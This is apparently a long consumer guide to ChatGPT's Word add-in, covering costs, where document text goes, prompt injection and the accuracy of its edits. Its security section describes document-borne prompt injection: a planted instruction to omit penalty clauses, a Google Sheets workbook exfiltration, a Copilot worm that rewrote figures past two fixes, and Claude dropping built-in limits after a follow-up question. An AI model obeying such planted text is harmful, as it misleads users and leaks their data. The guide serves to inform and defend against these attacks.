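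OpenAI publishes no numerical limit for Word on the Free plan. Its Word help page says only that the plan's token limits apply, and its PowerPoint page lists "limited usage access" for Free and Go users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, these users have unlimited everyday text chats in ordinary ChatGPT but separate limits on file uploads, data analysis and other tools. Word is probably one of the limited tools. Free users therefore can't tell in advance how many long reports their allowance will cover, and only a small group of Free and Go users can buy credits to continue.

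Organisations have more ways to pay. On the Business plan, each seat has its own usage limit and buying credits is optional, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Enterprise and Edu customers on credits buy one shared pool, with no cap per person by default. A few people rewriting long documents could use up a large share of it, so administrators may want to set spending limits for each group. Customers billed in dollars pay for what they use, less any discount in their agreement.

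### Models and rates

In Word, Free and Go users get only GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Plus and Pro subscribers can choose among Luna, the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol (the default) and the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lists the same four models for Business, Enterprise and Edu, with Sol as the default where available, but administrators can turn each model on or off, and the choice also depends on the region.

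OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* lists the rates in dollars. Its *ChatGPT Rate Card (Credit based Pricing)* lists credit rates for organisations, and its page about personal plans lists those for individuals. At the end of November 2026, the rates for Word per million tokens were as follows:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 (5 credits) | $0.02 (0.5 credits) | $1.20 (30 credits) |
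| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 (50 credits) | $0.20 (5 credits) | $12.00 (300 credits) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 (100 credits) | $0.40 (10 credits) | $20.00 (500 credits) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 (250 credits) | $1.00 (25 credits) | $50.00 (1,250 credits) |

Every credit figure is 25 times the corresponding dollar figure, so one credit covers 4 cents' worth of use at the dollar rates. Customers may pay more or less than that for a credit, depending on their contract, currency and any discount.

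Sol's price may not last. The model cost $5 per million input tokens at launch, and OpenAI describes the lower price as a promotion running at least until 21 November 2026. The rate card still listed the lower price a week later. The promotion doesn't make a plan's included allowance last longer, so it helps only customers who pay in dollars or purchased credits.

The Word add-in doesn't have OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Sol in Work and Codex and is introducing it in ordinary chat for some Enterprise workspaces. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of the add-in's default model. A company billed in dollars might therefore pay less to have ChatGPT Work revise a document than to have the add-in do it, if both used about the same number of tokens.

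### What a 10,000-word report costs

To find the cost of a request in dollars, multiply each kind of token by its rate and divide the total by a million:

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

The rates are in dollars per million tokens. Cached tokens count only at the cached rate, so the input figure should exclude them.

A 10,000-word report is about 13,300 tokens. Reading it once cost about 7 cents at Sol's launch rate of $5 per million tokens, and costs 5.3 cents at the current rate of $4.

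Suppose the user asks for a 600-word executive summary, which is about 800 tokens. The output costs 800 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.6 cents, and the prompt itself adds almost nothing. This brings the total to 6.9 cents, or about 1.7 credits.

Suppose the user makes ten requests about the same report, and each produces 800 tokens. If the model has to read the whole report each time, the ten requests cost 69 cents. If OpenAI can reuse the report after the first request, the other nine readings cost about half a cent each. The total is then 26 cents, made up of 5.3 cents for the first reading, 4.8 cents for the other nine and 16 cents for the output.

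A full rewrite costs more than a summary because output tokens on Sol cost five times as much as input tokens. If the model reads the 10,000 words and produces a new version of the same length, the output alone costs 26.6 cents and the whole request about 32 cents. When only three paragraphs need work, asking for changes to just those is cheaper and easier to check.

The next table repeats these sums for each model at the November rates.

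| Model | One summary | Ten requests, no caching | Ten requests, with caching | One full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 cents | 3.6 cents | 1.5 cents | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 cents | 36 cents | 15 cents | 19 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.9 cents | 69 cents | 26 cents | 32 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17 cents | $1.73 | 65 cents | 80 cents |

For the summary, Luna costs about a nineteenth as much as Sol, Terra roughly half as much, and Astra exactly two and a half times as much. A hundred such summaries would cost 36 cents at Luna's list price, which probably helps OpenAI offer Word on the free plan. But a cheaper model saves money only if its work is good enough, because ten minutes of an employee's time spent correcting a summary costs far more than the 6.5 cents saved by choosing Luna.

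The figures with caching are close to a best case. OpenAI's API generally caches only the text from the start of a request up to the first difference from an earlier one, and the cached text expires after a while. If ChatGPT changes a sentence on the first page and the add-in sends the revised report with the next request, most of the text may count as new input. Editing the document between requests could therefore bring the cost closer to 69 cents than to 26. OpenAI hasn't said how often caching works in Word.

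The sums also leave out the conversation history. The add-in may resend earlier replies with each request so that the model can follow what the user means by "make that shorter". Over ten requests, this would add about 36,000 input tokens, or 14 cents on Sol without caching. Starting a new conversation for an unrelated task avoids some of this cost.

### Why a real task uses more tokens

These examples count only words. If the add-in sends the document as OOXML, the model also has to process the formatting markup, which can make a heavily formatted page several times as long as its plain text.

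The model's reasoning also adds to the token count. Before answering, a reasoning model produces intermediate text that the user may never see in full, and OpenAI's API charges for it as output. More reasoning doesn't change the price of a token, as OpenAI notes on its dollar rate card, but it can change how many tokens a task uses. One request may also take several rounds, each with its own input and output, as the model reads a section, makes an edit and checks the result.

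Suppose markup makes the report four times as long, at 53,200 tokens, and Sol produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its 800-token summary. The input would cost 21 cents and the output 22 cents, for a total of 43 cents, or almost 11 credits. That is about six times the earlier figure for the same summary. The fourfold length and the amount of reasoning are invented, but neither would be surprising.

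OpenAI's estimates for the other two programs are in this higher range. It says a typical PowerPoint task with GPT-5.5 may use 10 to 50 credits per message, or 40 cents to $2 at 4 cents a credit. For Excel, it estimates 5 to 20 credits, or 20 to 80 cents. It gives no estimate for Word. The PowerPoint figure may be out of date, since OpenAI's November rate cards repeat the same range even though the default model is now GPT-5.6 Sol. Building slides involves placing shapes and choosing layouts, so a short edit in Word should usually cost less, though a long report with many tables might not.

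OpenAI charges organisations on credits about 10 credits for an ordinary chat message with GPT-5.6 Sol, however long it is, and nothing for messages in the faster Instant mode. The simple summary would cost 1.7 credits in Word instead of about 10 in a chat with Sol, but the version with markup and reasoning would cost slightly more in Word. Pasting the report into an Instant chat would use no credits, but the user would lose the formatting and have to copy the result back.

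Dollar contracts can carry extra charges. When a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, the input and cached rates double and the output rate rises by half. That is about 204,000 words, so only a very long document, or a shorter one with a lot of markup, would reach the threshold. OpenAI exempts Codex from this increase when people sign in with a ChatGPT account, but it doesn't exempt Word. Processing data in a particular region can add 10%.

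A company's costs depend heavily on how its employees use the add-in. A firm of 50 people who each make ten requests a day for 20 working days would make 10,000 requests a month. If every request cost as much as the simple summary, the firm would pay about $690, compared with about $4,300 if every request involved the markup and reasoning in the second version. Before setting a budget, the firm could give the add-in to a few people for two weeks and see how many credits or dollars their normal work uses. Individuals can measure a typical request by checking Settings > Usage in ChatGPT before and after it, as long as they aren't running Codex at the same time.

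## Where does the document's text go, and how could it leak?

When someone uses ChatGPT in Word, text from the open document travels over an encrypted connection to OpenAI's servers, and the model's reply comes back the same way. Copies may remain on the user's computer and at OpenAI. OpenAI explains what happens to these copies more fully for Excel than for Word. The Excel details below date from July 2026 and the Word details from September.

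| | Excel | PowerPoint | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI receives | Prompt, attachments, relevant spreadsheet content | Prompt, attachments, slides the user makes available, content from connected apps | Not specified |
| Storage on the user's device | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deleting or downloading data in Settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs at OpenAI | Some, possibly for 30 days | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
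| Access by Microsoft | May read workbooks, attachments and prompts | May read files | May receive chats and attachments |
| Storage in a chosen region | Where available | Depends on the workspace | Not mentioned |
| Customer-held encryption keys | Yes | Depends on the workspace | Not mentioned |
| Compliance logs | Prompts and responses | Depends on the workspace | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's documentation on storage and logs in Excel probably applies to Word too, because the three programs share one add-in. It is less certain that the add-in sends the same proportion of a Word document as of a workbook, because it needs different code to read each kind of file.

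### What leaves the computer

The amount of content an add-in sends can differ between Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as a test of a rival product shows. Pluto Security, a company that advises organisations on AI tools, examined the traffic from Anthropic's Claude for Word in 2026. It planted five marker values across an eight-section document, then asked Claude to multiply 47 by 23. The request to Anthropic contained all five markers, although the question had nothing to do with the document. In Excel and PowerPoint, Claude's first request contained only outline information, such as sheet names and slide layouts, and the add-in fetched the content later if the model needed it.

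ChatGPT may work differently, but until OpenAI says more, the safest assumption is that any request can send the whole document. Asking about one clause in section 4 of the consultancy's proposal might also send the client's name, all the fees and a colleague's margin comments.

An organisation can run a similar test on the ChatGPT add-in. Pluto used the web developer tools that work inside Office on a Mac, which it says take about five minutes to set up. A tester could put an unusual phrase at the end of a harmless document, ask an unrelated question and look for the phrase in the outgoing traffic.

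### What stays on the device and at OpenAI

OpenAI says that, for Excel, it stores the user's data "locally in the product". Word's sidebar can do the same, because it runs in an embedded browser, which Microsoft says supports local storage. If the sidebar stores conversations locally, old ones may not appear when the user opens Word on another computer, and someone who shares the user's computer account might be able to read them.

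OpenAI lets users of all three programs delete or download the add-in's data through its Settings. OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting the data there also removes anything from its servers.

OpenAI may also keep some "data logs" from Excel for 30 days for safety and integrity. It doesn't say what the logs contain, so a cautious user would assume they can include document text. OpenAI has the same reasons to watch for abuse in Word, but it doesn't give a retention period for Word.

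OpenAI lets some organisations choose how long it keeps their data, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. OpenAI doesn't say whether this choice covers conversations in Word. Retention settings may not cover an add-in. Anthropic, for example, says its own Office add-ins do not follow an organisation's custom retention settings.

### Who can train on the text

If the user has a personal plan, including Plus or Pro, OpenAI may use the document's text to train its models unless the user opts out. Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* describes training on prompts and uploaded content as the default, and the Word add-in follows the user's ChatGPT setting.

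PebbleFlow's *How Much Data Does ChatGPT Store About You?* quotes OpenAI's statement that, after a user opts out of training, it won't train on new conversations. Someone who wants to keep a document out of training should therefore turn the setting off, under Settings > Data Controls in ChatGPT, before using the sidebar. Opting out doesn't shorten how long OpenAI stores the text.

OpenAI says it doesn't train on inputs and outputs from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default. This is the clearest data commitment it makes for Word. It doesn't cover an employee who signs in with a personal account, even when they are working on their employer's document.

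OpenAI's staff may still see the text. According to a summary by Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software, authorised employees may open Enterprise conversations to resolve incidents, recover conversations with the customer's permission, or meet legal requirements. On the Business plan, the reasons include engineering support and investigating possible abuse, and outside contractors may sometimes have access. The summary uses the plan's old name, ChatGPT Team, so the rules may have changed since.

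OpenAI encrypts business data in transit and in storage. This protects it from someone who intercepts the traffic or steals a disk, but OpenAI still has to decrypt the text so the model can process it.

### What Microsoft may read

OpenAI warns Excel users that Microsoft "may have the ability to read" their workbooks, attachments and prompts under its marketplace terms, and gives a similar warning about PowerPoint files. Its help page for Word has no such warning. In the store listing for all three programs, OpenAI says that some data, such as chats, attachments, workbooks and presentations, may go to Microsoft and OpenAI so that the add-in can read and update files. The examples don't include Word documents, but the add-in has to read and update those too.

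Microsoft's *Marketplace Terms* (2026), in force since 27 May, contain no clause about reading customers' documents. The privacy section mostly covers data that Microsoft may give to a publisher such as OpenAI, namely a customer's contact information, transaction details and usage information. Otherwise, it refers customers to Microsoft's privacy statement and their own agreements with Microsoft. OpenAI may have been referring to other terms or an earlier version, or may have meant only that Microsoft's software handles the file whenever an add-in reads it.

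The add-in probably makes little difference to Microsoft's access to the document itself, because a proposal saved on SharePoint is already on Microsoft's servers, under whatever agreement the user's company has signed. Microsoft's access to prompts and replies is less clear. In Pluto's test, Claude's add-in sent them to Anthropic without using a Microsoft server, but OpenAI includes chats among the data that Microsoft may receive.

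Microsoft also makes publishers responsible for their own privacy practices, so a customer who objects to what happened to a document at OpenAI would normally have to complain to OpenAI.

### Regions, keys and logs

Some organisations must keep client data in a particular region. OpenAI offers data residency, which stores content in a chosen region, and inference residency, which also runs the model there. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten storage regions for eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, but only three where the model can run: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

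OpenAI says that new features don't qualify unless it names them in that document. In November 2026 the document listed conversations, uploaded files and Codex, among others, but not the Word or Excel add-ins. OpenAI's Excel instructions, however, say that both kinds of residency are supported where available. Because OpenAI's statements about Excel conflict, a company that must keep its documents in Europe should ask for written confirmation about Word. That confirmation still wouldn't cover text stored on an employee's laptop or sent to a connected app.

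According to *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, OpenAI is gradually letting Business customers choose a storage region, but this choice doesn't determine where the model runs. Data for safety and abuse monitoring stays in the United States.

Enterprise customers can also hold the master key to their stored content. OpenAI encrypts the content with one key, then has the customer's key service encrypt that key with a master key that OpenAI never holds. To read the content later, OpenAI has to ask the customer's service to unlock the first key, so the customer can cut off access by withdrawing permission. This protects stored copies, but the model still needs readable text while it works on a request. OpenAI excludes features that are still in testing from this arrangement. The Word add-in isn't in testing, but OpenAI doesn't say that it's covered.

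Compliance logs let an organisation see what its employees sent to ChatGPT and what came back. Enterprise and Edu customers can feed these logs into software that searches records for a lawsuit or looks for leaks of sensitive data. OpenAI's announcement of the Word version to these customers doesn't mention the logs. An administrator can check whether they include activity in Word by typing a distinctive phrase into the Word sidebar and searching the logs for it. According to OpenAI, the log service keeps data for only 30 days, so an organisation that needs older records has to download them before they expire.

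Microsoft's audit tools may not record what ChatGPT's add-in sends. Pluto found that they didn't record traffic from Claude's add-in, and Anthropic's compliance logs didn't cover it either. A company in that position would have no central record of which documents had left its systems.

### How a document can give the model orders

Text can also leak when every setting is correct, because the document may contain instructions meant for the model. A language model receives the user's request and the document's content as one stream of tokens. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to follow only the user's instructions, but the model can still follow instructions in the document by mistake, which makes prompt injection possible.

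Suppose the consultancy asks ChatGPT to summarize a 40-page tender document from an unfamiliar company, and the document contains an instruction for AI assistants to leave out the penalty clauses. A person who noticed the instruction would find it suspicious, but the model might follow it and produce a summary that looks normal.

Stealing text is harder than distorting a summary, because the attacker also needs a way to get the text out. Connected apps can give an attacker more private material to reach and more ways to send it out. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a demonstration by Check Point Research in which content from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT leaked to another account. Security Arsenal knew of no real attacks that used the technique. The stolen data went through OpenAI's servers, which most companies allow, so ordinary network monitoring would be unlikely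 to detect it.

### The Google Sheets disclosure

OpenAI's Google Sheets extension has had a serious flaw of this kind. *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, by the security firm PromptArmor, reports that a malicious instruction in one sheet could make the extension leak workbooks from across the user's account. The user only had to make an ordinary request. In the firm's demonstration, 12 workbooks leaked even though the user had set the extension to ask before making edits.

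PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI by email on 8 May 2026 and received an automated reply the same day. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May. After hearing nothing more, it published its findings on 27 May. By then, people had downloaded the extension more than 185,000 times. OpenAI reportedly released a fix on 31 May.

This doesn't establish that the Word add-in has, or ever had, the same flaw. The Sheets extension runs on Google's platform with permissions granted through Google, while the Word add-in uses Microsoft's interface. The Word add-in can't open other files on the computer, so an attack there would reach less data unless connected apps gave it access to more. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* also points to risks specific to spreadsheets, including built-in features that contact the internet or run small programs, and the habit of importing data that nobody has read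 closely.

It doesn't show that Word is safe either, since the model in Word also reads text written by strangers. OpenAI's help page for Word warns about mistakes and unwanted changes, but not about prompt injection.

### How well defences have worked

The closest evidence about Word comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that instructions in a document could make Copilot change figures in a user's draft and copy the instructions into the new file, where they could affect the next person's work. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that the attack still worked when he disclosed it on 28 July 2026, 144 days after he first warned Microsoft.

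Microsoft had tried twice to stop the attack. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, a redesigned editing feature blocked Måløy's original wording in early April, but he succeeded with different wording the same week. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and he got past that the next day. The software developer Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, was not surprised that Microsoft had found no mitigation for the full class of attack.

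Copilot and the ChatGPT add-in are different products, and Måløy's attack altered documents rather than stealing them. But GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model, so the second fix's failure is a reason not to rely on a newer OpenAI model alone to stop prompt injection in Word.

Companies have had more success fixing particular leaks. Ramp, a finance software company, fixed a leak in its AI spreadsheet on 16 March 2026, after PromptArmor disclosed it in February. OpenAI has published a paper on stopping its agents from leaking data through web addresses. The blogger behind Embrace The Red welcomed the paper in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The blogger had reported a leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, but the company showed little interest in fixing it at the time. Microsoft blocked the same leak in its Bing chatbot that May.

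Blocking a route through which text could leak can work even when the model fails to detect an attack. But a malicious document could still distort a summary or change a figure, and attackers may find another route.

### Precautions

The most useful precaution is to keep strangers' documents separate from private material. The consultancy could open the tender by itself, with no connected apps in use, and ask for the summary there, rather than pasting the tender into the confidential proposal, which would give the model both texts at once. The user should then check the summary against the original, especially amounts, dates and anything that seems to be missing.

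Telling ChatGPT to ignore instructions in the document may help, but it isn't reliable protection. Pluto found that in Excel and PowerPoint, Claude stopped following its built-in instructions not to contact outside services after one follow-up question from the user. An approval prompt can also fail, as one did in Google Sheets.

For a confidential document, the user can work on a copy without names, fees, comments or sections irrelevant to the task. If the copy would still reveal too much, it's better not to open the sidebar.

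Organisations can allow only the connected apps that people need for work, and keep the add-in off for teams whose contracts forbid sending text to an outside AI company. Microsoft advises customers to check each add-in's permissions, privacy statement and licence terms. It also publishes Publisher Attestation reports, in which developers answer questions about how they handle data, but these are self-assessments and can't replace a customer's own review. Carleton University lets its users turn on low-risk add-ins from verified publishers, but requires a data protection assessment for the rest. In a similar review of ChatGPT for Word, an organisation should get OpenAI's written answers on retention, storage regions, encryption keys and compliance logs before anyone uses the add-in on a client's documents.

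## How good are its edits?

Nobody seems to have measured how often ChatGPT makes mistakes when it edits in Word. By early December 2026, one reviewer had published a hands-on comparison, and there was apparently no controlled study. The rest of the evidence is indirect, from tests of OpenAI's models in other programs and a large trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It suggests that ChatGPT will get most simple edits right but sometimes change things the user didn't mention, and that the damage grows with longer documents and repeated edits.

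### One reviewer, two tasks

Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance writer reviewing for TechRadar, compared ChatGPT and Copilot in Word on two tasks in September 2026. He first asked each assistant to create a reusable holiday-planning template in a blank document. Copilot produced a conventional one, with sections for transport, accommodation, daily plans, activities, dining and packing. ChatGPT added places for reservation deadlines, travel times, backup plans and ideas not yet in the itinerary, and it kept the daily plans looser. Schwartz preferred ChatGPT's template because it was more flexible, though he thought Copilot's was easier to start using.

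For the other task, editing, Schwartz pasted in a very long set of instructions for an Airbnb, selected a rambling section and asked ChatGPT to shorten it without losing anything a guest would need. ChatGPT replied that the text repeated the delivery instructions and had too much detail about spare supplies. It suggested keeping the Wi-Fi details, the plant-watering schedule and anything about keys, and condensing the rest. Copilot offered rewritten versions, which the user can adjust in a suggestion box and then insert. Schwartz didn't name a winner on this task. He liked Copilot for quick changes when he knew exactly what he wanted, and ChatGPT when he wasn't sure what the text needed.

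The review shows that the add-in can handle ordinary jobs and that one experienced writer found its advice useful. It is weak evidence of accuracy because Schwartz knew which assistant had produced each result and reported only one attempt at each task, and a model may answer the same request differently the next time. He described ChatGPT's plan for the Airbnb text but didn't say whether the shortened version kept every key and password. A stronger test would use many documents, hide which assistant had edited each one, and have several people count the facts that changed. Lawyers or editors may have run tests like this for themselves, but most coverage of the launch only reported OpenAI's announcement.

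### Tests of OpenAI's models in Word files

The closest indirect evidence is *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight AI agents on 642 editing tasks in Word. One was Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, the add-in's default model for Plus and Pro subscribers. A typical task was to make a word bold, or to insert a chart and label it. A program opened each finished document in Word and checked whether the right object had changed in the right way. It also checked some of the things that should have stayed the same.

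*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could restore formatting that had been removed from one object, such as a paragraph, table or header, in a real document from the web. Some instructions listed every change, some named a similar object to copy, and some left the agent to work out the right format from the rest of the document. A separate check looked for changes elsewhere in the file.

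The table gives the share of tasks that passed. Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol in WordEval and the older GPT-5.5 in WordInferBench. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Opus 5 and Opus 4.6.

| Task | Codex | Claude Code | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordEval: one edit | 67.6% | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| WordEval: several edits together | 61.5% | 84.4% | 69.4% |
| WordInferBench: every change listed | 55.4% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
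| WordInferBench: copy a named object | 43.6% | 77.1% | 43.3% |
| WordInferBench: work out the format | 25.7% | 40.7% | 34.0% |
| WordInferBench: rest of the document unchanged | 62.7% | 90.6% | Not reported |

Codex failed a third of the WordEval tasks. In more than half of those failures, it returned no document or a damaged one. The Word add-in should be less prone to this because it edits an open document through Word's own interface, while some of the agents took the file apart and rewrote its markup. Of the working documents Codex returned, about 82% passed, close to the 83% average for people. The add-in could do better or worse than that, because Codex ran with a high reasoning setting and OpenAI hasn't said how much reasoning it allows in Word.

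The last row of the table matters most to someone editing a finished document. In 37% of its tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 failed the check that everything outside the target had stayed the same. Some of those failures may have been missing or unreadable files, but Ding and colleagues also found altered text, and formatting that had spread to unrelated objects. Claude Code failed the same check in only about 9% of tasks.

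OpenAI says that tables may need manual adjustment in Word, and the two studies help explain when. Tables were among the easiest features in WordEval, where agents did well at merging cells and evening out row heights, but the hardest in WordInferBench, where the agent had to restore borders, shading and text formatting across many cells. The agents in WordEval had a lot of trouble with pictures, headers and footers.

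Both studies cover carrying out instructions in Word and don't measure whether a rewritten paragraph reads well. Microsoft researchers co-wrote both, and Microsoft sells a rival assistant, but the methods are public and neither study tested Copilot in Word.

### What repeated editing does to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens when a model makes twenty rounds of changes to a document and nobody checks its work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation.

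The method uses edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers chained ten of these pairs to make 20 edits and scored how much of the original content survived. They tested 19 models on real documents, mostly of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, alongside irrelevant files on the same topic.

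| Model and document | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4, documents of about 750 words | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4, documents of about 7,500 words | 90.1% | 59.9% |

About 80% of the decline came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the document's score by at least a tenth, so the decline was less gradual than the averages suggest. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure within the first two edits in 14% of runs, and within 20 edits in 55%. Someone using it could therefore see several flawless edits in a row before a serious error.

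When weaker models damaged a document, they mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Users are more likely to miss these errors, because a report with a wrong figure still looks complete. Reorganising a whole document, for example by splitting, merging or sorting its contents, caused more damage than local changes to wording.

These percentages aren't error rates for the Word add-in. DELEGATE-52 used plain text files, and in the main test the model had to write out the whole changed document each time. An add-in that replaces one paragraph leaves the others alone. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 simple tools for editing files, its final score fell slightly, to 68.3%. The add-in's models are all newer than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's models have improved quickly on this test. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%.

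Microsoft's later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and says that commercial products can reduce the damage with extra verification. The benchmark is still good evidence that long documents and long runs of unchecked edits increase the risk of damage.

None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that Free and Go users get in Word. Smaller models generally did worse in DELEGATE-52, so those users should probably check its edits more carefully than subscribers who use Sol.

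### Four ways an edit can go wrong

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can change text the user meant to keep, but doesn't say how often this happens.

A user might ask ChatGPT to correct the spelling in a clause and find that it has also changed "reasonable efforts" to "best efforts". This may commit the consultancy to more work, even though it looks like a harmless improvement. There is good evidence that models make unrequested changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits, the models shifted the meaning more than the students did when revising their own work. The models were small, including GPT-5 mini, and they also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to do more than they were asked.

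Lost qualifications are harder to spot because removing them often makes the sentence clearer. For example, ChatGPT might shorten the proposal's claim that a new system "should cut costs by about 10% if volumes stay the same" to "will cut costs by 10%", which turns the consultancy's forecast into a promise.

In one of the student essays, the student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. The new sentence was grammatical, but its argument no longer made sense.

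In the same passage, the model added that the tension caused by self-driving cars would last until production costs fell. The student's passage didn't mention production costs, though the idea may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's comments. Adding material this way can lead to invented facts. If the consultancy asks ChatGPT to make its case more persuasive, the new version might cite a nonexistent survey in which 68% of similar firms saved money. The risk is probably highest when the user asks for more text than the notes can support. None of the tests described here counted invented citations, so there is no good estimate of how often ChatGPT would add one in Word.

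Damaged formatting can be invisible on the page. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent that types bullet characters in front of each line instead of creating a Word list. Similarly, if the model types "1.", "2." and "3." as ordinary text, the clauses look correct until someone inserts a new one and the others don't renumber.

### Does an assistant in Word save time?

The best evidence from real offices is about Copilot. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Copilot in the Microsoft programs they already used, including Word. The researchers compared the two groups over six months using Microsoft's activity records.

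Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, out of almost 12. The results for Word were weaker:

| Measure, for regular Word users | Average before the trial | Change with access to Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in Word per week | 1.6 hours | No clear change |
| Time to complete a document | 187 hours | 5 hours less, which could be chance |
| Time to complete a document with several contributors | 288 hours | 42 hours less |
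| Time to complete a document with one contributor | 158 hours | No clear change |

The completion times run from a document's creation to its completion, so they include nights, weekends and time spent on other work. Finishing a shared report 42 hours sooner therefore doesn't mean anyone did 42 hours less work. The researchers suggest that Copilot may have helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits.

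An earlier analysis, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (January 2025), used data from 56 firms and reported that regular Copilot users completed documents 12% faster. The closest figure in the May version is about 5%, and it isn't statistically significant. The May version had data from more firms, focused on people who already used Word regularly, and accounted for the tendency of workers at the same firm to behave alike. The January analysis is therefore weaker evidence that AI speeds up writing in Word.

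The trial can't show whether ChatGPT in Word saves time today. The models it used were much older, Word was the least used of the three programs the researchers studied, and most participants' colleagues didn't have Copilot. The researchers also couldn't see what anyone wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the documents got better or worse.

Laboratory results are more favourable. In a 2023 experiment cited by Dillon and colleagues, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that people using ChatGPT for professional writing tasks worked considerably faster and produced better text. But the experimenters had chosen tasks that suited the tool, whereas an office worker has to find out which tasks suit it and then check the results.

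### When checking costs less than writing

An edit saves time only if asking for it, checking it and correcting it takes less time than doing the work by hand. Shortening section 4 of the proposal would probably save time. If ChatGPT cuts it from 1,000 words to 500, the user has to read 1,500 words to compare the two versions, which takes about eight minutes at a careful 200 words a minute. Making the cuts by hand might take half an hour or more, so the user could correct a few mistakes and still save time.

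A summary is easier to check for someone who knows the original. Someone who wrote a 10,000-word report can read a 600-word summary in three minutes and will probably notice if the main risk is missing. A manager who hasn't read the report can't notice that, and reading the report would take about 50 minutes at the same speed, which may be the work the manager hoped to avoid. The manager can check the figures in the summary but will have to trust ChatGPT about what it left out.

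Making an edit yourself can be better than checking ChatGPT's version when the edit is very simple or very difficult. Word's Find and Replace command is quicker than a prompt for changing a client's name in three places, and it won't change anything else. With an indemnity clause, a lawyer may have to think through every word of ChatGPT's version, which is most of the work of drafting it, and a missed error could do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

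Marked changes make an AI's edits easier to check. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who revised AI-written answers to patients' questions, found five cases in which the AI didn't follow an editing instruction exactly. In one, it deleted one item but left another that the doctor also wanted removed. The doctors said that highlighted changes helped them catch such errors quickly. Turning on Track Changes in Word should do the same for ChatGPT's edits, but the marks show only what changed, not whether ChatGPT missed an instruction or added a false sentence.

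Formatting is difficult to check by eye. Ding and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 pictures of documents before and after a change and gave it a list of possible differences. It found only about a third of the differences and often missed changes in font and spacing, so asking a model to look over the page is a poor check. People weren't reliable at formatting either. They took about six minutes per task on average and got everything right only 42.5% of the time. Word's Compare command is a better choice because it can list changes in formatting as well as wording.

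Someone who has accepted nine good edits may not read the tenth closely, and DELEGATE-52 suggests this is risky. It helps to check the document after each substantial edit, and to compare the final version with the copy saved before the first edit. If ChatGPT changed a payment date in the third edit, comparing the seventh version with the eighth won't show the change, because both contain the wrong date.

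## Why does OpenAI offer an assistant inside a Microsoft product?

OpenAI sells an assistant inside Word because people already write documents and work on them with colleagues there. It can win those people as customers without persuading them or their employers to give up Office. Microsoft may lose some Copilot sales to the add-in, but it owns part of OpenAI, gets a share of its revenue and still sells Word subscriptions.

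### Investor, customer and owner of Word

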